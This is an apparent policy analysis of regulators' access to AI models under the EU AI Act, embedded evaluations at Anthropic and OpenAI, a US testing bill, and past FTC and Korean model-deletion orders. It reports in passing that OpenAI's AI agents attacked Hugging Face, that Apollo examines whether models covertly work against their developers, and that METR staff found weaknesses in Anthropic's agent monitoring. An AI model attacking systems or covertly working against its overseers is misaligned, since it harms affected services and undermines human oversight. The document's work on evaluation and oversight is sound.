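Article 74 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and mostly gives its powers to national market surveillance authorities. Paragraph 12 entitles them to full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as they need it for their tasks. They can get this access remotely where appropriate and with security safeguards.

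Paragraph 13 is much stricter about source code. An authority can see the code only if it makes a reasoned request and two conditions are met. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the authority must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. An investigator who wants to know what went into a model can therefore ask for the data early, but can ask for the code only as a last resort.

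Article 74(13) does not mention a model's parameters, but Annex VII lets the bodies that certify some high-risk systems examine them as a last resort. A provider could argue that legislators knew the difference between code and parameters and deliberately left parameters out of Article 74. Nobody is likely to test this argument soon, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as KIberblick reports.

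### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two frontier models that are unusually good at hacking. The Commission's power to demand access had been enforceable for five weeks, but the timing alone does not show that it used that power.

The evidence suggests that ENISA got access to Mythos by agreement. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, two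 months before it could be fined for refusing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* says the two sides were negotiating terms for secure access. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that Anthropic granted the access after discussions with the Commission. None of these reports mentions a formal request. The Next Web calls the arrangement voluntary, though it also presents the tests as an example of regulators' powers under Article 55. That article sets out providers' duties; the power to demand access is in Article 92 and belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA.

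The threat of compulsion may still have helped. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that a Commission spokesperson said in the spring that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Neither side has said whether this influenced Anthropic. OpenAI needed much less persuading. ENISA had already received an earlier OpenAI model built for cybersecurity, and it had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

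Because access was voluntary, Anthropic chose which model to provide. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The news site Techzine reports that Britain's AI institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get it either. Anthropic and the Commission have not said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. A version with strict safeguards could give different results from one without them, so a regulator should get written confirmation of the exact version and settings before it starts testing.

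### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily promised outside evaluators deeper access by letting them work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend less on the model than on whether the company monitors every use of it and responds to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells monitoring software and does this kind of evaluation, but the sequence of events supports it.

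Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication, a point Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also stresses.

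The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the estimate was quite uncertain. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

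Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report. To avoid helping rival developers, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and list in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check the report's conclusion without the evidence itself.

Access still revealed information that the public did not have and that an outsider could not have learned by querying Claude. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) used non-public material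 to review another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research. It found that the report did not support its own conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors' terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

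| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run; can sample checkpoints |
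| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; publishes some findings |

Transluce says this is not employee-like access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive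 conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

A regulator with legal powers would not have to accept most of these terms. It could keep trade secrets confidential and still base a decision on them, and it would choose its own witnesses. It might also use what the assessors have already found. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive Transluce's complete findings, and the FTC could issue a civil investigative demand for them, or for METR's unredacted evidence from Anthropic. If it did this often, companies would probably stop inviting evaluators in.

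### The US bill to demand code, data and weights

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would make the Department of Energy test every AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. Developers would have to take part and hand over, on request, any materials the testing programme needs, which may include the source code, training data, weights and details of the training.

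The bill would bar a developer that did not comply from releasing its model and fine it at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. The FTC's daily penalty for ignoring a section 6(b) order is far smaller. The ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using the model internally while paying the fines.

The bill contains no rules for protecting what developers hand over. It calls for a "secure" programme and classified testing, but does not specify where the department should keep the weights, who may handle them, or when it must delete them. Other federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but that does not prevent hacking. The department is a more plausible custodian than most, since its laboratories guard nuclear weapons secrets and own some of the world's largest computers.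 Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money for this work. It adds that the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, would amount to regulation in practice, although the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no further action by June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under the bill's wording, the materials "may include" weights, so the department could settle for on-site inspection. A better draft would make inspection the default and require the department to justify taking a copy.

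### Inspecting on site or taking a copy

For a closed frontier model, on-site inspection is usually better than taking a copy of the weights. Most of what evaluators learned in 2026 came from internal reports, interviews, monitoring systems and usage data, and a regulator with only the final weights would have had none of these. For example, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had similar success at OpenAI.

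Copies also go out of date within months, but the regulator has to guard each one for as long as it is valuable. Even careful organisations have security failures. METR (2026) gives every unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its output. Attackers still stole one of METR's API keys in 2026. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes no sensitive information leaked. If the attackers had taken weights instead, the damage would have been permanent.

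The main argument for taking a copy is that inspectors can then test the model independently of the company. Inspectors on site use the company's machines, and the company can probably see what they are testing. A dishonest company could show them a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Inspectors can make this harder by bringing their own tests and choosing without notice which servers to examine. They can also compare cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a model's files. Altering a single weight changes the code, so if the inspected model and the one that serves customers have the same fingerprint, they are the same model. Engineers can confirm under oath which files are in use. These checks are not foolproof, but the company would need several employees to lie to get round them.

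The regulator can also preserve evidence without holding its own copy. It can order the company to keep a sealed copy, or have the cloud provider store an encrypted one to which only the regulator holds the key. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA plan a secure testing platform for advanced models by the end of 2026, which might allow tests in a neutral environment.

Giving the regulator a copy of the model makes sense when a leak would do little harm. For example, a small facial-recognition model from ten years ago runs on an ordinary computer and is worth almost nothing to a thief. If the model is open-weight, the regulator can download the files itself. Italian officials could have downloaded and examined DeepSeek's weights while the company was denying that European law applied to it, although they would not have found the training data there.

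The hardest part of inspecting a model on site is finding the people to do it. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months to answer a few questions about one company. An AI Office with a few dozen staff cannot do that for every major developer, so it will need the outside experts that Article 92 allows. The obvious candidates are organisations such as METR and Apollo, but they rely on the same developers to give them access voluntarily. Before appointing them, the Commission should ask what they would lose if the company disliked their findings.

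## The deletion orders made so far

Regulators have ordered few companies to delete models built on unlawful data. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss new scholarship, Margot Kaminski lists seven companies that the FTC ordered to delete models between 2019 and 2024. The table adds two more FTC orders from 2024 and one from South Korea.

| Date | Company | Violation | What it had to delete | Duty towards third parties | Agreed or contested |
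|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceived Facebook users to get their data | The data and any algorithms derived from it | Name everyone who had received the data | Company did not respond |
| May 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Photos, face data and models | None | Agreed |
| March 2022 | WW and Kurbo | Collected children's data without parents' consent | Data and models | None reported | Agreed |
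| June 2023 | Ring | Let staff watch customers' videos; poor security | Videos, face data and models, with an exception | None | Agreed |
| June 2023 | Edmodo | Collected pupils' data without valid consent | Models | None reported | Agreed |
| 2024 (announced December 2023) | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that led staff to accuse innocent customers | Photos and any algorithms developed with them | Instruct recipients to delete as well | Agreed |
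| 2024 | X-Mode | Sold location data that revealed visits to sensitive places | Location data and products derived from it, with exceptions | Tell recent customers that the data should go | Agreed |
| 2024 | Avast | Sold browsing data while promising to block tracking | Browsing data and algorithms derived from it | Unclear | Agreed |
| 2024 | Cerebral | Passed patients' data to advertisers | Data not needed for treatment or payment | Unclear | Agreed |
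| January 2025 | Alipay | Built a score on data sent without users' consent | The scoring model | The order went straight to the recipient | Imposed |

Eight of the ten companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether deletion was justified in their cases. Cerebral, a telehealth company, only had to delete data. Amazon received similar terms for its voice assistant in 2023. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), it had to delete inactive children's accounts and some voice recordings, and could no longer train algorithms on them. It could apparently keep the models it had already trained.

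### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica offered political campaigns a way to target voters by personality. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's written decision in the case, describes how the company got its data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a survey app on Facebook for the company. Participants received a few dollars each. When half of them refused to share their Facebook data, the app began promising not to download their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs anyway. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on participants' friends, so about 250,000 to 270,000 participants gave the company access to some 50 to 65 million other people's profiles.

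Kogan used the participants' survey answers and the pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the participants' friends, who had not taken the survey, and the company could match the scores to voter records. If the FTC had ordered the company to delete only the Facebook data, the company could have kept the algorithm and scored anyone else whose likes it obtained.

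After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, certified that they had done so, but the FTC found that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it.

Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. It never answered the complaint the FTC issued in July 2019, so the agency's rules allowed it to treat the allegations as true. The bankruptcy trustee did not object but commented on the draft order, which led to small changes in the clauses on company records. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the former chief executive, settled separately. According to the FTC's announcement, both agreed to destroy the data and the work derived from it.

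The FTC's *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the order's effective date to destroy the Facebook data and "any algorithms or equations" derived from it in whole or in part. Britain's data protection authority had an interest in some of the same material, so for anything officials held, the ten days began when they returned it. The company also had to give the FTC a sworn list of the people it had shared the data with, including their addresses and phone numbers, but it did not have to tell them to delete anything.

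This is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. Phillips explains in detail why the company's promises were deceptive, and he cites Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC prohibit more than the exact violation it found. But he mentions the algorithms only in a sentence describing the clause, and he does not explain why they had to be deleted. A company that wanted to keep its model would force the Commission to explain that.

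### Everalbum

Everalbum was the first company still in business to receive such an order. It ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and developed face recognition technology. According to EPIC (2021), a privacy organisation, Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they switched the feature on. But it gave that choice only to some users, in Illinois, Texas and Washington state. For everyone else, the feature was on and they could not turn it off. It also kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after saying it would delete them.

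The FTC charged Everalbum only with making those two false statements. The complaint also suggested that Everalbum had trained its technology on improperly obtained photos, and the law firm Perkins Coie found it odd that this uncharged conduct shaped a large part of the remedy. FTC orders often go beyond the charges to prevent similar violations, but if Everalbum had fought the case, it could have argued that destroying its models had little to do with the charges.

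Everalbum signed the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which gave it 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) it had made without consent, along with the "Affected Work Product". This term, which the FTC has used in several orders since, meant any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part with biometric information from users of the Ever app. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

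Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and complained that the Commission had let earlier violators keep their algorithms. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes his statement with approval. The FTC also had few other sanctions available. When the World Privacy Forum criticised the lack of a fine, the FTC (2021) replied that the FTC Act does not allow civil penalties for a first offence of this type. In April 2021, before the order became final, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual route to recover money in court.

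Kaminski suspects that some commissioners promoted deletion as a replacement for these lost powers. The timing only partly supports this, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement both came before the Supreme Court's decision, though by January 2021 the FTC knew that it might lose.

The order probably harmed Everalbum less than its wording suggests. The company had closed the Ever app in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the settlement, and said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It then renamed itself Paravision and kept selling face recognition to businesses and governments. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision stated that it trained its products on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and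 images bought from suppliers, and that it had not used Ever's photos to train any product it sold. It also said its technology ranked among the best in the world. Paravision had evidently found other training data and rebuilt its product. The published report contains one sentence about the deletion itself, stating that the company had submitted the required statements on time.

### Kurbo, Edmodo and Ring

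Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. Kurbo and WW had collected children's personal information, including health data, without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies their settlement as the first to require the deletion of algorithms under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. That law allows fines for a first offence, so the FTC could seek both a fine and deletion. The companies paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*.

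WW and Kurbo could keep a child's data if a parent agreed afterwards, but they had to tell the FTC how many accounts they had contacted and confirm that they had destroyed the rest of the data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). The clause requiring them to delete models has no such exception. It covers anything developed even partly with personal information collected from children through Kurbo, according to the wording quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Read literally, it would require the companies to delete a model trained on a thousand children's data even if every parent had later agreed.

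The order against Edmodo, an online platform for schools, is narrower. The only models that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023) requires the company to delete are those developed with children's information that it had collected with neither a parent's consent nor a school's authorisation. The order also excludes services that Edmodo provided to foreign governments. There may have been little left to delete. THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023) reports that Edmodo closed its American service in September 2022, while under investigation, and promised to delete all students' and teachers' data.

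Ring, Amazon's doorbell and security camera company, got the most lenient terms on deleting models. The FTC accused it of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and of security so poor that hackers took over people's cameras. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covers only models that Ring had developed from videos that were recorded before March 2018 and that its staff had reviewed and labelled. Ring had to delete such a model only if it knew of the model's connection to those videos or could reasonably identify it. Even then, it could keep the model if deletion was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive swore to this and gave a reasonable explanation.

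One possible reason is that Amazon had the money to litigate and negotiated harder than a start-up could. Another is that nobody could reliably trace which models had used a batch of labelled videos more than five years earlier. Both reasons would also apply to a frontier developer, which would probably ask for the same exception.

### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, two contractors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of crimes. Many of the images were of poor quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

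Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. False alarms were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not track its errors afterwards.

In the earlier cases the FTC objected mainly to how companies had obtained, kept or handled people's data. Its main complaint against Rite Aid was how the company's face recognition system affected customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos and any algorithms developed with them, and to instruct third parties to do the same. According to the HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days for its own deletions and 60 days to identify and instruct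 the third parties.

Rite Aid's duty to contact third parties was an advance on the Everalbum order, because a retailer that buys face recognition from a contractor may have no model of its own to delete. But Rite Aid only had to pass on the instruction to delete. It could not fine a contractor that ignored the instruction, and the contractor had not signed the settlement.

Kaminski discusses an article by the legal scholar Christina Lee, who argues that the Rite Aid order based deletion on how the algorithms were used, while earlier orders based it on data. Lee compares use-based deletion to the recall of a defective product. She is right that the FTC's reasons had changed, but the deletion clause still depended on data, because it covered only algorithms developed with Rite Aid's photos. A contractor that had trained its face recognition model entirely on other pictures could keep it, even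 if the model had produced every false match. The five-year ban instead protected customers from such a model.

No order in the table made a company destroy a model solely because of what the model did. A regulator who wants to order this can cite Rite Aid as a case brought over what a model did, but not as precedent for the remedy.

The settlement needed approval from a bankruptcy court as well as a federal district court, because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the ban was due to end.

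### Abandoned products

In five of the eight FTC cases that covered models or similar products, the business or system at issue had already ended by the time of the order, at least in the United States. Rite Aid had stopped using its system about three years before the FTC announced its order. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Everalbum had closed its app, and Edmodo had left the American market. Avast, an antivirus company, had sold customers' browsing histories through its subsidiary Jumpshot, which it shut down in January 2020, four years before the FTC announced the settlement.

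X-Mode is one of the exceptions. It traded in phone location data and was still doing so, under the name Outlogic, when the FTC acted. The FTC's order let the company keep its old data and the products made from it if it got people's consent or altered the data so that it no longer identified anyone or revealed sensitive places.

Investigations take years, and a company under investigation has good reason to drop a product before it settles. By then a deletion clause does it little harm, and the FTC can announce a remedy that sounds severe. The clause may still be useful, since it stops the company from reviving or selling the model. But a company's acceptance of such a clause is poor evidence that a company would give up a model that was earning most of its revenue.

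### South Korea and Texas

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay, a payments company in the Chinese Ant Group, to destroy a scoring model that used data on about 40 million users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. Alipay calculated the scores for Apple to estimate how likely a customer was to have too little money in their account when Apple charged them. Kakao Pay had sent Alipay the data without its users' consent, and most of those users did not use Kakao Pay to pay Apple. The commission also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won.

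Alipay had received the data from another company, as Clarifai had from OkCupid. The FTC settled with OkCupid and issued no order to Clarifai, but the Korean commission directed its order at Alipay, which had the model, and did not need Alipay's agreement. Ordering the company that has the model is the better approach if the law allows it, because the company that collected the data usually cannot delete another company's model. But such an order is harder to enforce abroad, because Korean officials cannot simply enter a foreign company's data centre, and a model that produces one number per customer is easy to copy.

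In February 2022 Texas sued Meta, accusing it of capturing millions of Texans' face data from Facebook photos without their consent in order to suggest whom to tag. The state asked for deletion as well as money. Meta had already announced in November 2021 that it would switch off face recognition on Facebook and delete the face data of more than a billion people, but it planned to keep the software behind the system. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years in a settlement that did not require deletion.

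Texas could demand a penalty for each violation, so it could accept money instead of deletion. The FTC did not have that option when it negotiated with Everalbum. A frontier developer facing a regulator that can impose large fines will probably offer money too, and the regulator may well prefer that to years of litigation over a model that will be obsolete by the time the case ends.

### The FTC's change of policy

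In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the AI Action Plan followed in July. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The instruction covers every final order, including the old deletion orders. Cancelling a deletion order would probably not restore the model, since the deadlines passed long ago, but it could free the company from reporting duties and restrictions on future training.

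In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the first AI order it set aside under the plan. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, which had a feature that wrote customer reviews. In 2024 the Commission alleged that this feature had little use except to produce fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. The order restricted an AI product because of what customers might do with it, but it did not require Rytr to delete a model.

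Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains the reversal. (The law firm had represented Everalbum, so it knows such orders from the company's side.) The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, found that the original complaint had not described a violation. It did not allege that Rytr had deceived anyone, that the tool was inherently deceptive or that Rytr knew of customers using it to deceive. They also found no evidence of substantial injury to consumers. They wrote that the old theory would let the FTC condemn anyone who makes pencils or printers. Rytr agreed to the reversal. In the past 25 years, the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times, almost always to modify it rather than set it aside.

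Rytr makes use-based deletion harder to obtain from the present FTC. A regulator worried about a model's misuse would need evidence that the model has hurt someone or is likely to. Rytr does not rule out deletion in a case like Rite Aid, where the FTC described thousands of false matches and customers whom staff had searched or thrown out. It also does not affect data-based deletion, where the company obtained the data unlawfully.

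The evidence on data-based deletion is a speech and some settlements. At a privacy conference on 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, also quote him as saying that no option had been ruled out but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". The FTC's settlement with OkCupid, published the same day, had no deletion clause, and neither did its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data.

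Later cases fit the same pattern. DiResta's August 2026 survey of the FTC's AI cases describes bans on false claims and several large money judgments, but no deleted models. Most of those cases concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, so there was no unlawfully trained model to delete. The last FTC order requiring a company to destroy products built on unlawful data seems to be the one against the location-data broker Gravy Analytics, which the Commission finalized in January 2025, days before the change of administration.

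Hughes and Whitford associate deletion with Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden and used it more than anyone else. The Commission was already using it under Joseph Simons, a Republican appointed by Trump, when it adopted the Cambridge Analytica order and proposed the Everalbum settlement. The July 2019 vote to bring the Cambridge Analytica case was unanimous. A later Commission could return to deletion without a new law, and so could the current one if it found a case that Meador thought extreme enough.

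### No frontier model so far

No regulator or court is known to have destroyed a frontier model. The models in these cases predicted personalities, recognised faces or scored payment risk, and none was a large general-purpose model. The companies and regulators have not published how large the deleted models were, how many copies existed or what it cost to replace them, so the cases can't be used to estimate how deletion would affect a frontier developer.

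In a private lawsuit filed in December 2023, the *New York Times* asked a federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. But Kaminski observes that model deletion has hardly come up in litigation. In the largest settlement so far, reached in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete any model.

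## The legal power to order deletion

Most companies that had to delete models had agreed to do so in a settlement. If a company refuses, the regulator has to find a law that allows deletion and defend the order in court. In the United States, the dispute would mainly be over what kinds of orders the FTC can issue. In Europe, much depends on whether a trained model still contains its training data, and judges in copyright cases face a similar question.

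### Orders related to the violation

The FTC Act does not mention deleting models. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, the agency could enforce the law only by ordering businesses to "cease and desist", and businesses could effectively violate those orders without penalty (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2026). Congress has since added penalties and other remedies. But over the past 20 to 30 years the FTC has increasingly ended its cases with consent orders, so judges have had few chances to rule on its newer remedies.

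The older rulings give the FTC fairly broad power to prohibit more than the exact violation it found, which lawyers call "fencing in". The American advertisers' association, ANA (2025), lists the leading Supreme Court cases. In *Jacob Siegel* (1946), the Court said it would not interfere with the FTC's choice of remedy unless the remedy had "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". In *Ruberoid* (1952), it added that the FTC must be able to "close all roads to the prohibited goal".

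If a company builds a face recognition model almost entirely from photos it obtained by deception, deletion passes this test easily, because a company that kept the model would still be profiting from the photos. The connection weakens as the unlawful share of the training data shrinks, and the dispute then becomes whether deletion is proportionate.

### AMG Capital and section 13(b)

The US Supreme Court set the most serious recent limit on the FTC's remedies in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies made short-term loans on misleading terms. A customer who expected to repay $390 on a $300 loan could end up paying $975, because the fine print renewed the loan automatically. The FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction without first holding its own hearing. The trial judge ordered Tucker to pay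 $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that an injunction is not the same as an award of money, and that section 13(b) is about stopping present and future violations. It applies to someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and does not mention past violators. Congress had allowed refunds elsewhere in the Act under strict conditions, and he reasoned that it was unlikely to have let the FTC avoid those conditions by going straight to court.

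The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that the term "algorithmic disgorgement", which sounds like what the Court had ruled out, is misleading (*The Deletion Remedy*, 2025). According to Kaminski's review in Jotwell, he argues that a deletion order controls the company's future conduct and does not make it pay anything, so a court can still grant it as an injunction. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, also wrote in 2022 that the FTC could still obtain a wide range of non-monetary remedies. They expected it to keep seeking deletion until a court ruled that it had exceeded its authority. No court is known to have decided the question.

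Wilf-Townsend is clearly right that deletion is not a payment, but it is less clear that deletion only prevents future violations. A company that collected data deceptively in 2022 and stopped in 2023 can argue that it is no longer breaking the law. The FTC would have to reply that the company uses people's data without permission every time it runs the model, and that this use is itself a violation. It would need to allege this in its complaint, which it did not do against Everalbum. The company could also quote Commissioner Chopra's remark about the fruits of Everalbum's deception, which makes deletion sound like a remedy for past violations.

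The company might add that Congress dealt with ill-gotten gains in section 19 of the Act, which provides for refunds and the return of property. Section 19 applies only if the FTC starts its administrative case within three years of the violation, and only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In the OkCupid case, the FTC did not open its investigation until almost five years after the photos were transferred.

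The FTC can avoid some of these objections by holding its own hearing under section 5, which the AMG ruling did not change. Section 5 covers a company that "has been or is using" an unfair or deceptive practice, so a past violation is enough. But an order under section 5 is still an order to cease and desist. In *Heater v. FTC* (1974), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the FTC could not use such an order to make a company repay its customers, because that would redress past harm. Many of the largest American AI developers have their headquarters in that court's territory.

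In reply, the FTC could cite *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977). The manufacturer of Listerine mouthwash had claimed for decades that the product prevented colds, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an FTC order to correct the claim in future advertisements. The judges accepted that customers would go on believing the claim after the old advertisements stopped, so the order prevented continuing harm. A model trained on unlawful data is a fairly close parallel, at least if the company is still using it, but the FTC's argument is weaker if the company has already shelved the model.

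### LabMD and specific orders

A company can also challenge the wording of an order. At LabMD, a medical laboratory, someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, which exposed a file of patients' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. LabMD successfully challenged that wording, even though it had already stopped operating.

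In *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down the order. The judges assumed for argument's sake that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but objected that nobody could tell what the order required. They imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of violating it by omitting a security measure, "x". If one expert testified that a reasonable programme needs x and an equally qualified expert disagreed, the order would not help the judge decide between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return to request y and then z, until the court was managing the company.

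The penalty at the time was up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation, and the judges thought it unfair to impose it for disobeying an unclear order. They also objected that the order contained no prohibitions, and suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

An order to delete one named model by a set date is much more specific than the LabMD order. The FTC's usual phrase, "developed in whole or in part" with the unlawful data, is riskier. If the company trained a second model on the outputs of the first, two experts could easily disagree about whether it developed the second "in part" with the data, and a judge might refuse to punish the company for keeping that model. The FTC could reduce the risk by naming the models and forbidding the company to use, sell or keep them. A company can challenge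 an FTC administrative order in any circuit where it does business, so a national AI developer could choose the Eleventh Circuit.

Another part of the ruling may matter more for frontier models. The judges said that harm to consumers is not enough to make a practice unfair; it must also violate a well-established policy found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. Most FTC deletion cases involved a broken promise or a specific law on children's data. Developers of large language models took much of their data from public web pages and had promised nothing to the people who wrote them. The FTC would have difficulty calling that deception. To call it unfair in the Eleventh Circuit, the FTC would need to identify the policy that scraping violates.

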